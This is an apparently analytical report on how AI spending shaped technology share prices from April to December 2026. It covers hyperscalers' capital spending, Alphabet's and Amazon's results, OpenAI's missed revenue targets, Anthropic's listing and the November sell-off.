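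Chipmakers as a group recovered quickly, helped by the same spending announcements that hurt Meta's and Microsoft's shares. The Philadelphia semiconductor index, which had fallen 3.6% on 28 April, rose 2.3% on 30 April and closed at a record on 1 May. Sosnick had expected such a recovery if the hyperscalers kept or raised their spending plans.

Nvidia was the main exception. It lost only 1.6% on 28 April, but it fell 4.6% on 30 April, and by 1 May it had fallen for four days in a row and lost 8.4%. Some analysts blamed competition, because Alphabet was starting to sell its own AI chips and Amazon said its chip business had passed $20 billion in annualised revenue. Sherwood News' *Stocks climb to new record high as traders digest Big Tech earnings* instead attributed the fall to spending shifting from Nvidia's type of chip towards memory and other hardware. Both explanations concern which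 companies would receive the spending rather than whether OpenAI could pay its bills.

The results addressed part of the worry about OpenAI. All three cloud businesses met or beat forecasts, and Google and Microsoft were still short of capacity, so OpenAI's missed targets were probably not a sign of weaker demand everywhere. That was good news even for Oracle, which might one day need tenants other than OpenAI.

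It is less clear how much demand had moved to OpenAI's rivals. Anthropic's contract probably accounted for most of the increase in Google Cloud's backlog, which suggests that some had. Azure, the cloud most closely tied to OpenAI, grew as fast as analysts expected, but that is weak evidence about OpenAI. Azure was short of capacity, so Microsoft could have given any servers that OpenAI did not need to other customers.

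None of the results included OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI's new commitment to Amazon's chips added to its obligations. Investors who feared on 28 April that OpenAI had promised to spend more than it could afford had no reason to change their minds two days later.

### Investors who disagreed

Talley Leger, chief market strategist at Wealth Consulting Group, told Bloomberg that it was healthy to question the spending but that the results "reinforce the strategy". Paul Nolte of the investment firm Murphy & Sylvest told Reuters that some companies were starting to report a return on their investment, "which is new". Both were more positive than the falls in Meta's and Microsoft's share prices would suggest.

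Stock analysts were also divided. JPMorgan stopped recommending Meta's shares and cut its target price from $825 to $725, which was still 18% above Meta's closing price. Six other brokerages also lowered their targets for Meta. Wells Fargo raised its target for Microsoft to $625, more than 50% above that day's close, even though Microsoft's shares had fallen after each of its last three earnings reports, all of which beat forecasts. Microsoft's shares regained 1.6% on 1 May, according to Briefing.com's *S&P 500 and Nasdaq Composite notch record highs on mega-cap growth* (2026).

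One analyst said of the evening's results, "We didn't learn anything," in Semafor's *Investors grapple with Big Tech’s AI spending spree* (2026), because nobody yet knew whether AI would ever earn margins like those of software. Software companies keep most of each extra sale because another copy costs them almost nothing, whereas every answer from an AI model uses chips and electricity. Microsoft's AI sales seemed to earn much thinner margins than software, and Google Cloud's higher profit came during a shortage, when customers had little choice about what they paid.

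## Later results and market falls, May to December 2026

Google Cloud's revenue grew 63% in the first quarter of 2026, 82% in the second and 103% in the third. Alphabet's shares rose 10% after the first-quarter results, then fell more than 7% after the second-quarter results and almost 13% after the third. Demand for AI computing kept strengthening after April, but investors became much less willing to accept the cost of meeting it.

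### The June fall in the Magnificent Seven

deVere Group said at the end of June that the Magnificent Seven had lost $2.3 trillion of market value in a month. Other estimates make such a loss plausible, though they cover longer periods. According to IBTimes Australia's *Alphabet Stock Plunges 13% in Worst Day Since IPO* (2026), which cites Yahoo Finance, Alphabet lost about $1.4 trillion between its record high in May and 29 October. It was worth about $3.5 trillion at that day's closing price, so it must have been worth about $4.9 trillion at its peak. On 23 July a fall of a little over 7% cost its shareholders about $275 billion, which puts its value the day before at about $3.9 trillion. Alphabet alone had therefore lost about $1 trillion in roughly two months.

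Shares in the other hyperscalers had fallen too. *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026) reported that in late July Microsoft's shares were down 21% for the year and Meta's 9.8%, while Amazon's were roughly flat. All three had lost between 10% and 12% since just before the April results. None of these figures covers June alone, so they support deVere's account of a large fall but don't confirm its total.

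Investors still backed AI in June. The Philadelphia semiconductor index was up 106.6% for the year in mid-June and 101% at the end of the month. Investors were selling the companies that bought servers and keeping those that supplied the parts, much as they had on 30 April, when Meta and Microsoft fell and the chip index rose. That changed in July, when the chip index lost 17% in a little over three weeks.

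### Why Alphabet fell and Amazon rose in July

Alphabet (2026) reported on 22 July that its revenue had risen 24% to $119.8 billion and its cloud revenue 82% to $24.8 billion. The company also raised its 2026 capex guidance from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, and its free cash flow turned negative for the first time since it went public in 2004. Bloomberg's index of the Magnificent Seven lost 4.8% the next day, its worst fall since April 2025.

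A week later Amazon raised its capex plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, and its shares rose more than 10%. Sandeep Nambiar, co-founder of the investment firm OneCap, told Mint that the only difference was whether cloud revenue grew in the same quarter. That cannot be right, because Google Cloud had just grown by 82%, far more than analysts had forecast.

The size of the budget increases does not explain the reactions either. Amazon raised its budget by 10%, while the midpoint of Alphabet's range rose 8%. Jason Lemire of Bold Wealth Partners told Bloomberg that capital raises, negative cash flow and rising debt had all made the shares riskier. But negative cash flow does not explain the reactions, because Amazon's free cash flow had turned negative as well.

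Profit distinguishes the two companies better. In April Amazon forecast second-quarter operating income of no more than $24 billion, and it earned $27.5 billion. Amazon reported that operating income at AWS rose 63%, from $10.2 billion to $16.6 billion, compared with a 23% rise in the first quarter. Investors could see more of the spending coming back as profit than they had been told to expect. They were also used to Amazon spending nearly all its cash, whereas Alphabet had been the cash-rich company in the group.

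Share prices before the results may have mattered too. Amazon's shares had gained nothing since January, so their price reflected little good news. But Microsoft rose 9% after its results while Meta fell 9%, though both had looked cheap beforehand. Microsoft had traded at 19 times expected profits, against a ten-year average of 27, and Meta at 14 times, against an average of 20.

By July, strong cloud growth no longer protected a company that surprised investors with weak cash flow. In April, Alphabet had reported excellent cloud sales, a budget increase of less than 3% and $10.1 billion of free cash flow. In July, its cloud sales were even better, but the percentage increase in its budget was almost three times as large and it had no free cash flow.

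Apple's shares gained 15% in July and contributed more points to the S&P 500's rise in 2026 than any other company's. Bloomberg attributed this to Apple's low spending on AI. The shares rose even though higher memory prices had forced Apple to charge more for MacBooks and iPads.

### OpenAI's revenue: $50 billion or $68 billion

In August the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue rose 18% from the first quarter, to $6.7 billion, and that its loss grew. Anthropic's revenue rose more than 50%, to $11.6 billion, and it made a small operating profit for the first time, according to Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*. OpenAI told investors that its growth had sped up since it released new models in July.

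OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rose by about half, to $10 billion, according to Expansión's *OpenAI no logra generar los ingresos que esperaba y enciende las alarmas* (2026). Press reports in late September put the company's annualised revenue at $68 billion, but new reports on 8 October put it at $50 billion.

The higher figure for OpenAI's revenue came from investors who tried to calculate it by Anthropic's method, which treats sales made through cloud companies differently, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Revenue in September Was Lower Than Previously Reported* (2026). The $18 billion difference was not a loss of sales. If a customer pays $100 for an AI model through a cloud company that keeps $30, the AI company could count either the whole $100 or the $70 it receives as revenue, though the customer's demand is the same in both cases.

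The difference in method affects any comparison of the two labs, including the one that reassured investors in April. OpenAI then had annualised revenue of about $25 billion, against Anthropic's $30 billion. If Anthropic's method had raised OpenAI's figure by the same proportion as it did in September, the figure would have been about $34 billion, putting OpenAI ahead. The true adjustment was probably smaller, because OpenAI had only just won the right to sell through Amazon and Google. By the second quarter, the same adjustment would not have put OpenAI ahead. It would have raised OpenAI's $6.7 billion to about $9.1 billion, well below Anthropic's $11.6 billion.

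The lower figure still meant that OpenAI's annualised revenue had doubled in about five months. But the Nasdaq Composite fell 1.25% on 8 October, and chipmakers and cloud companies were among the stocks that lost value. Futures on technology shares recovered the next day, Euronews reported. OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. It told prospective investors that annualised revenue would reach $70 billion by the end of the year.

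### The late-October results

Meta reported first. Its revenue and forecast beat analysts' expectations, but its shares fell 7.1% on 22 October. Danni Hewson of AJ Bell said in FinanzNachrichten's *Nasdaq Pulls Back Sharply As AI Concerns Resurface* that investors lost enthusiasm once they understood how much money Meta would need to raise. In January, a strong sales forecast had outweighed a much larger budget. Also on 22 October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said demand for smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave was enormous but a shortage of capital was holding them back. The Philadelphia semiconductor index fell 6.7% that day.

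Microsoft and Alphabet followed on 28 October. Azure's revenue grew 48%, up from 40% in the first quarter, and Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after hours, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Microsoft's capex for the quarter was $45.2 billion, less than analysts had predicted. Amy Hood attributed this to late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers and said that demand still exceeded supply. The same report gave investors faster growth and lower spending than they had expected, so it is unclear which of the two lifted the shares.

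Alphabet's report contained the year's best cloud figures. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion, and its operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion. Its operating margin was 36%, up from 33% in the first quarter. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet Shares Extend Decline To 13.7%, Biggest Drop On Record* put its backlog at $561 billion, up from $462 billion in March. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026) reported that Alphabet's Class A shares nevertheless closed 12.64% lower on 29 October. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value, one of the largest one-day losses for an American company up to that time.

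| Alphabet | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue ($bn) | 20.0 | 24.8 | 30.7 |
| Cloud growth | 63% | 82% | 103% |
| Search growth | 19% | 17% | 12% |
| Free cash flow ($bn) | 10.1 | −5.9 | −9.1 |
| Capex guidance for 2026 ($bn) | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Share price the next day | +10.0% | fell over 7% | −12.6% |

Alphabet's free cash flow and search growth both worsened as its share price fell. Search growth had barely slowed by July, so cash flow and the larger spending budget better explain that month's fall. In October investors had weaker search results to worry about as well. Search advertising brought in $63.3 billion, below the roughly $65 billion Wall Street had expected. Jeffrey Wlodarczak of Pivotal Research said that pessimists would call this the first quarter in which AI had begun to seriously hurt Google's search business.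 If they were right, Alphabet's spending was replacing some of its most profitable revenue as well as adding new revenue.

Alphabet's managers disagreed. Philipp Schindler blamed exchange rates and conditions among retail and media advertisers, while Sundar Pichai said that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years. More searches do not settle the question, because Alphabet earns money from a search only if someone clicks on an ad.

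Earnings per share were also well below consensus, at $2.12 against about $3.02. An unrealised loss on Alphabet's stake in SpaceX accounts for more than half of the gap. Without investment losses, earnings would have been $2.67. In April, a gain on such stakes had lifted Alphabet's reported earnings to nearly double the consensus, and few commentators objected.

Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion and its capital spending was $51.4 billion, but the operating figure was after a $5.2 billion payment for an old European fine, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Without the fine, free cash flow would have been about minus $3.9 billion instead of minus $9.1 billion. Alphabet also used cash to build up stocks of its own AI chips for sale, and some of the cloud division's 103% growth came from sales of those chips.

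Alphabet had plenty of money. During the quarter it sold $28.7 billion of bonds and raised another $12.4 billion by issuing new shares, more than four times what it needed to cover its negative free cash flow. It ended September with $265.1 billion in cash and securities, twice as much as in March. But companies usually issue shares when they expect to need capital for a long time, and new shares dilute existing shareholders. Analysts expected free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Anat Ashkenazi again forecast a significant increase in capex for 2027.

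Amazon reported on 29 October, and its shares fell about 7% after hours. Chittum reported that revenue and earnings missed forecasts, that advertising grew only 12% and that the company's holiday-quarter profit forecast was below Wall Street's. Free cash flow over the previous twelve months was minus $42.4 billion, compared with plus $1.2 billion in the twelve months to March. Demand for AWS remained high, but weaker growth outside the cloud business made Amazon's spending harder for investors to tolerate, as at Alphabet.

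### Capital spending beyond April's $725 billion

On 23 November IT-Online (2026) reported deVere's estimate that the largest American technology platforms would spend $803 billion to $828 billion in 2026. That is 11% to 14% more than the $725 billion that commentators quoted after the April results. The article put the platforms' third-quarter capex at about $227 billion, roughly 20% more than in the second quarter.

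However, the two totals probably do not cover the same companies. In its article, deVere did not name the platforms it counted, and later figures from three of the four hyperscalers add up to a much smaller increase.

| Company | Top of April guidance ($bn) | Latest figure by the end of October ($bn) | Change ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 190 | 205 | +15 |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | +20 |
| Microsoft | 190 | 170 | −20 |
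| Total | 580 | 595 | +15 |

Hood lowered Microsoft's spending figure to about $170 billion in October. That is consistent with the company's quarterly spending of $31.9 billion, a little over $40 billion and $45.2 billion, plus a forecast of more than $50 billion. The shortages that Karl Keirstead of UBS had asked about in April delayed part of the plan.

If Meta spent $145 billion, the top of its April range, the four companies would spend $740 billion in total. For the four to reach deVere's total, Meta would have to spend $208 billion to $233 billion. The third-quarter figure of $227 billion also seems too high for four companies. Alphabet and Microsoft accounted for $97 billion of it, and Amazon's plan implied an average of about $59 billion for each quarter after the first. That would leave about $71 billion for Meta, more than three times what it spent in the first quarter. Meta may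 have raised its spending plans considerably, but deVere more probably included other companies, such as Oracle.

Bloomberg's average of analysts' estimates is easier to compare with the April total because it covers the same four companies. In late July, before Amazon announced its increase, the average was $724 billion for 2026 and nearly $950 billion for 2027. On this evidence, the April total was a good forecast for 2026. Expectations for 2027 changed more, with analysts predicting that the four would spend about $225 billion more than in 2026.

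### The falls of November

The Nasdaq Composite set a record of about 27,600 on 6 October and closed at 22,618 on 20 November, a fall of 18%. The table lists the index's worst days among those mentioned in reports on this period, with the causes journalists and analysts suggested at the time.

| Date | Nasdaq Composite | Suggested causes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | −1.3% | OpenAI's lower revenue figure |
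| 22 October | −2.6% | Debt for data centres, Meta's need for capital, oil |
| 5 November | −5.5% | Election results, high share prices, profit-taking |
| 16 November | −2.5% | Nvidia's leadership crisis, warnings about debt |
| 20 November | −5.3% | Nvidia, Anthropic's stock market debut, interest rates |

The fall on 5 November was the Nasdaq Composite's largest since April 2025. The Nasdaq 100, which contains only the market's largest companies, fell 6.36%, according to finanzen.at's *Zurückhaltung in New York* (2026). deVere called it the index's worst session since March 2020. Estimates of the loss range from deVere's $2.3 trillion to $2.5 trillion in The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Another headline figure, $3 trillion, probably covers a wider set of shares.

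Most reports blamed the midterm elections for the fall. Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and several of their candidates had campaigned against the rapid spread of data centres. Gioino's (2026) *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* described a fear that new Democratic governors would pause construction. Yet the market had risen strongly on 4 November, when the results were already known. NDTV's *'Worst Drop In 19 Months'* suggested more simply that the market reversed because investors were taking profits after the rally. David Bahnsen of the Bahnsen Group told Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points, Dow Slides 1,833 Points in Tech Rout* that technology shares had lost any connection with reality and were still too expensive to buy.

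The losses on individual shares fit both accounts. Micron, a memory maker, fell 17.5%, AMD 17.3% and Nvidia 9.3%, while Alphabet lost 2.2%, Microsoft 3.6% and Meta 4.0%. If governors blocked data centres, suppliers would lose sales, but the hyperscalers would keep some of their cash. The suppliers had also risen the most in 2026, so their shareholders had the largest profits to take. A sudden loss of faith in the hyperscalers' returns on investment fits the pattern less well, because it should have hurt the hyperscalers more. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) noted that nobody had established that the election was the only cause.

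CzechCrunch's *Z premianta otloukánek, OpenAI zaostává* reported that Huang resigned from Nvidia in mid-November after reports of an affair with a former manager at a Singaporean firm whom American intelligence agencies regarded as a Chinese agent. The board reinstated him after eleven days. finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Nov. 16* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares fell 4.1% on 16 November, while Dell's fell 7.0% after warnings about debt across the industry.

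Four days later Nvidia's shares fell about 14%, even though it had just reported what Chuck Carlson of Horizon Investment Services called possibly one of the greatest quarters in corporate history. Philenews' *Wall Street* (2026), citing Reuters, linked the fall to an accounting inquiry by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The results showed no weakening in demand for chips, so much of the fall was about the company's management and accounts.

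Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time that week, raising $81 billion at $83 a share in the largest such offering ever. The shares closed 17.1% higher on their first day, 19 November, and then fell about 9% on the second, according to The Business Times' *US stocks*. Carlson and others had hoped that a successful debut would calm investors. A sale that large also takes money that investors might have put into other AI shares, though share prices don't show how much this mattered.

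Interest rates had also risen. Traders considered it almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise its main rate in December, because October's inflation was higher than expected. The yield on ten-year government bonds rose from 4.38% on 30 April to 5.15% on 16 November. That increase lowers the present value of a guaranteed $100 payment due in ten years from about $65 to $61.

Higher rates can help explain why technology shares were worth less than in the spring, but not why they fell on 22 October and 20 November. On both days, investors bought government bonds for safety, which lowered yields.

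All three main indices had fallen more than 10% from their peaks by 20 November. The S&P 500 had fallen for seven sessions in a row and lost 8.6% that week, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/20/2026* (2026). The Dow lost 8.0% and the Nasdaq Composite 10.0%. Reuters and CNN disagree about which index had its worst week since March 2020, with Reuters naming the Nasdaq and CNN the Dow.

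Kyle Rodda of the trading platform Capital.com later said that fears about AI revenue had driven the entire sell-off in October and November. That explanation fits 8 and 22 October and the reactions to Alphabet and Amazon reasonably well. It fits November less well, because politics, the Federal Reserve and a crisis at the most valuable chipmaker also affected the same shares. These causes could reinforce one another. High interest rates hurt a company more if it must keep raising money, and a data centre delayed by local opposition produces no revenue while its owner pays interest.

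David Kelly of JPMorgan Asset Management was less worried. In CBC Barbados' *Wall Street sell-off wipes out Nasdaq’s gains for the year*, a CNN report, he compared the correction to a mild cold that should pass in a week or two. The market rose in each of the next two weeks, but the Nasdaq still had its worst November since 2008.

### The Journal's December report on OpenAI

Shares fell again on 4 December after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier. That was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), the Hindustan Times' reprint of the Journal's article. The Guardian also reported the shortfall, and NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* put it at about $12 billion against a target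 of about $62 billion.

NDTV Profit interpreted the $62 billion as a year-end target, but OpenAI had told investors in October to expect $70 billion by then. The two figures are consistent if $62 billion was the target for the end of November. Growing from $50 billion to $70 billion in three months requires almost 12% growth a month, which gives about $63 billion after two months. OpenAI would then have to grow 40% in December alone to reach $70 billion.

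Like its April article, the Journal's December article relied on unnamed people familiar with the company. In April, OpenAI's sales were still growing quickly, and the Journal did not say by how much the company had missed its revenue targets. It blamed the miss on rivals, cancelled subscriptions and lost business customers. In December the Journal gave the size of the miss and reported that growth had stopped. It mainly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model, after strong sales of GPT-6 in September.

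In April OpenAI had called the report clickbait. In December a spokesperson instead pointed to advertising, new opportunities in cybersecurity and business revenue that had doubled in the third quarter, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. None of these points contradicts the November figure. Advertising in ChatGPT had reached $3 billion in annualised revenue, or 6% of the total, so it could not make up for much lost growth elsewhere.

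| | 28 April | 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | About $25bn and rising | $50bn, flat for two months |
| Its computing commitments | About $600bn | About $750bn |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.9% | −2.4% |
| Oracle | −4.1% | −9.5% |
| CoreWeave | −5.8% | −12.2% |
| Broadcom | −4.4% | −7.8% |
| AMD | −3.4% | −8.0% |
| Nvidia | −1.6% | −7.8% |

The closing prices for December come from Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks* and The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble*. Most of the companies fell about twice as far as in April. Nvidia fell almost five times as far, and the extra drop probably had little to do with OpenAI. Senators had questioned Huang about chip smuggling the day before, and Nvidia had not yet completed its quarterly filing. SoftBank fell as much as 10% in Tokyo, about as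 far as in April, and South Korea's main index, which is heavily weighted toward memory makers, lost about 5%.

An employment report added to the bad news that day. The American economy had lost 6,000 jobs in November. Forecasters had expected it to add more than 80,000. Investors still expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates the following week.

Anthropic's shares rose 4.1% on the same day. Luke Lango, a technology analyst, told Kiplinger that the news was arguably the worst since the sell-off began, but he thought demand had moved between companies rather than collapsed. Investors had heard the same argument in April, but it was stronger now that Anthropic was listed, had reported profits and traded 45% above its offer price. The argument was no more reassuring for Oracle than it had been in April, because Oracle had built for OpenAI.

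OpenAI's commitments rose from $600 billion in April to $750 billion in November, but fell from 24 times its annualised revenue to 15 times. The company also had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. However, the larger bills were now due sooner, and the ratio would keep improving only if revenue started growing again. Outside investors had already become warier, and OpenAI was now seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, instead of at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion.

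OpenAI was almost certain to meet the annual target that had caused concern in April. It had planned on $30 billion of revenue for 2026 and took in about $22.4 billion in the first nine months, so it needed another $7.6 billion in the fourth quarter, less than it had taken in during the third. OpenAI had raised its expectations so much since April that it could miss its December target by a wide margin and still finish well ahead of the plan it had then.

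### April's expectations by early December

The S&P 500 closed at 7,297 on 4 December, only 1.2% above its record of 30 April. The list below compares the main expectations around the time of the April results with what had happened by then.

| Expectation | Outcome by 4 December | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Azure would grow 39% to 40%, then slightly faster in the second half | It grew 48% in the third quarter | Exceeded |
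| Microsoft would stay short of computing capacity through 2026 | Demand still exceeded supply in late October | Yes, so far |
| Amazon would earn $20bn to $24bn of operating income in the second quarter | It earned $27.5bn | Exceeded |
| Amazon's free cash flow would turn negative in 2026 | It was minus $42.4bn over twelve months | Yes |
| The largest spenders would keep their capex guidance broadly stable | Alphabet and Amazon raised theirs, and Microsoft lowered its own | No |
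| The four hyperscalers would spend up to $725bn in 2026 | Later guidance pointed to a similar total unless Meta's plan had changed greatly | Probably close |
| Faster revenue growth by October would keep investors patient | Cloud growth sped up at Google and Microsoft, but Alphabet had its worst day ever | Growth came, patience did not last |
| Technology shares would keep rising | The Nasdaq set a record on 6 October, then stood 12% below it | Only until October |
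| OpenAI would take in $30bn of revenue in 2026 | It took in about $22.4bn in nine months | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI would list its shares by the end of 2026, as Altman wanted | It was preparing for a possible listing in 2027 | No |
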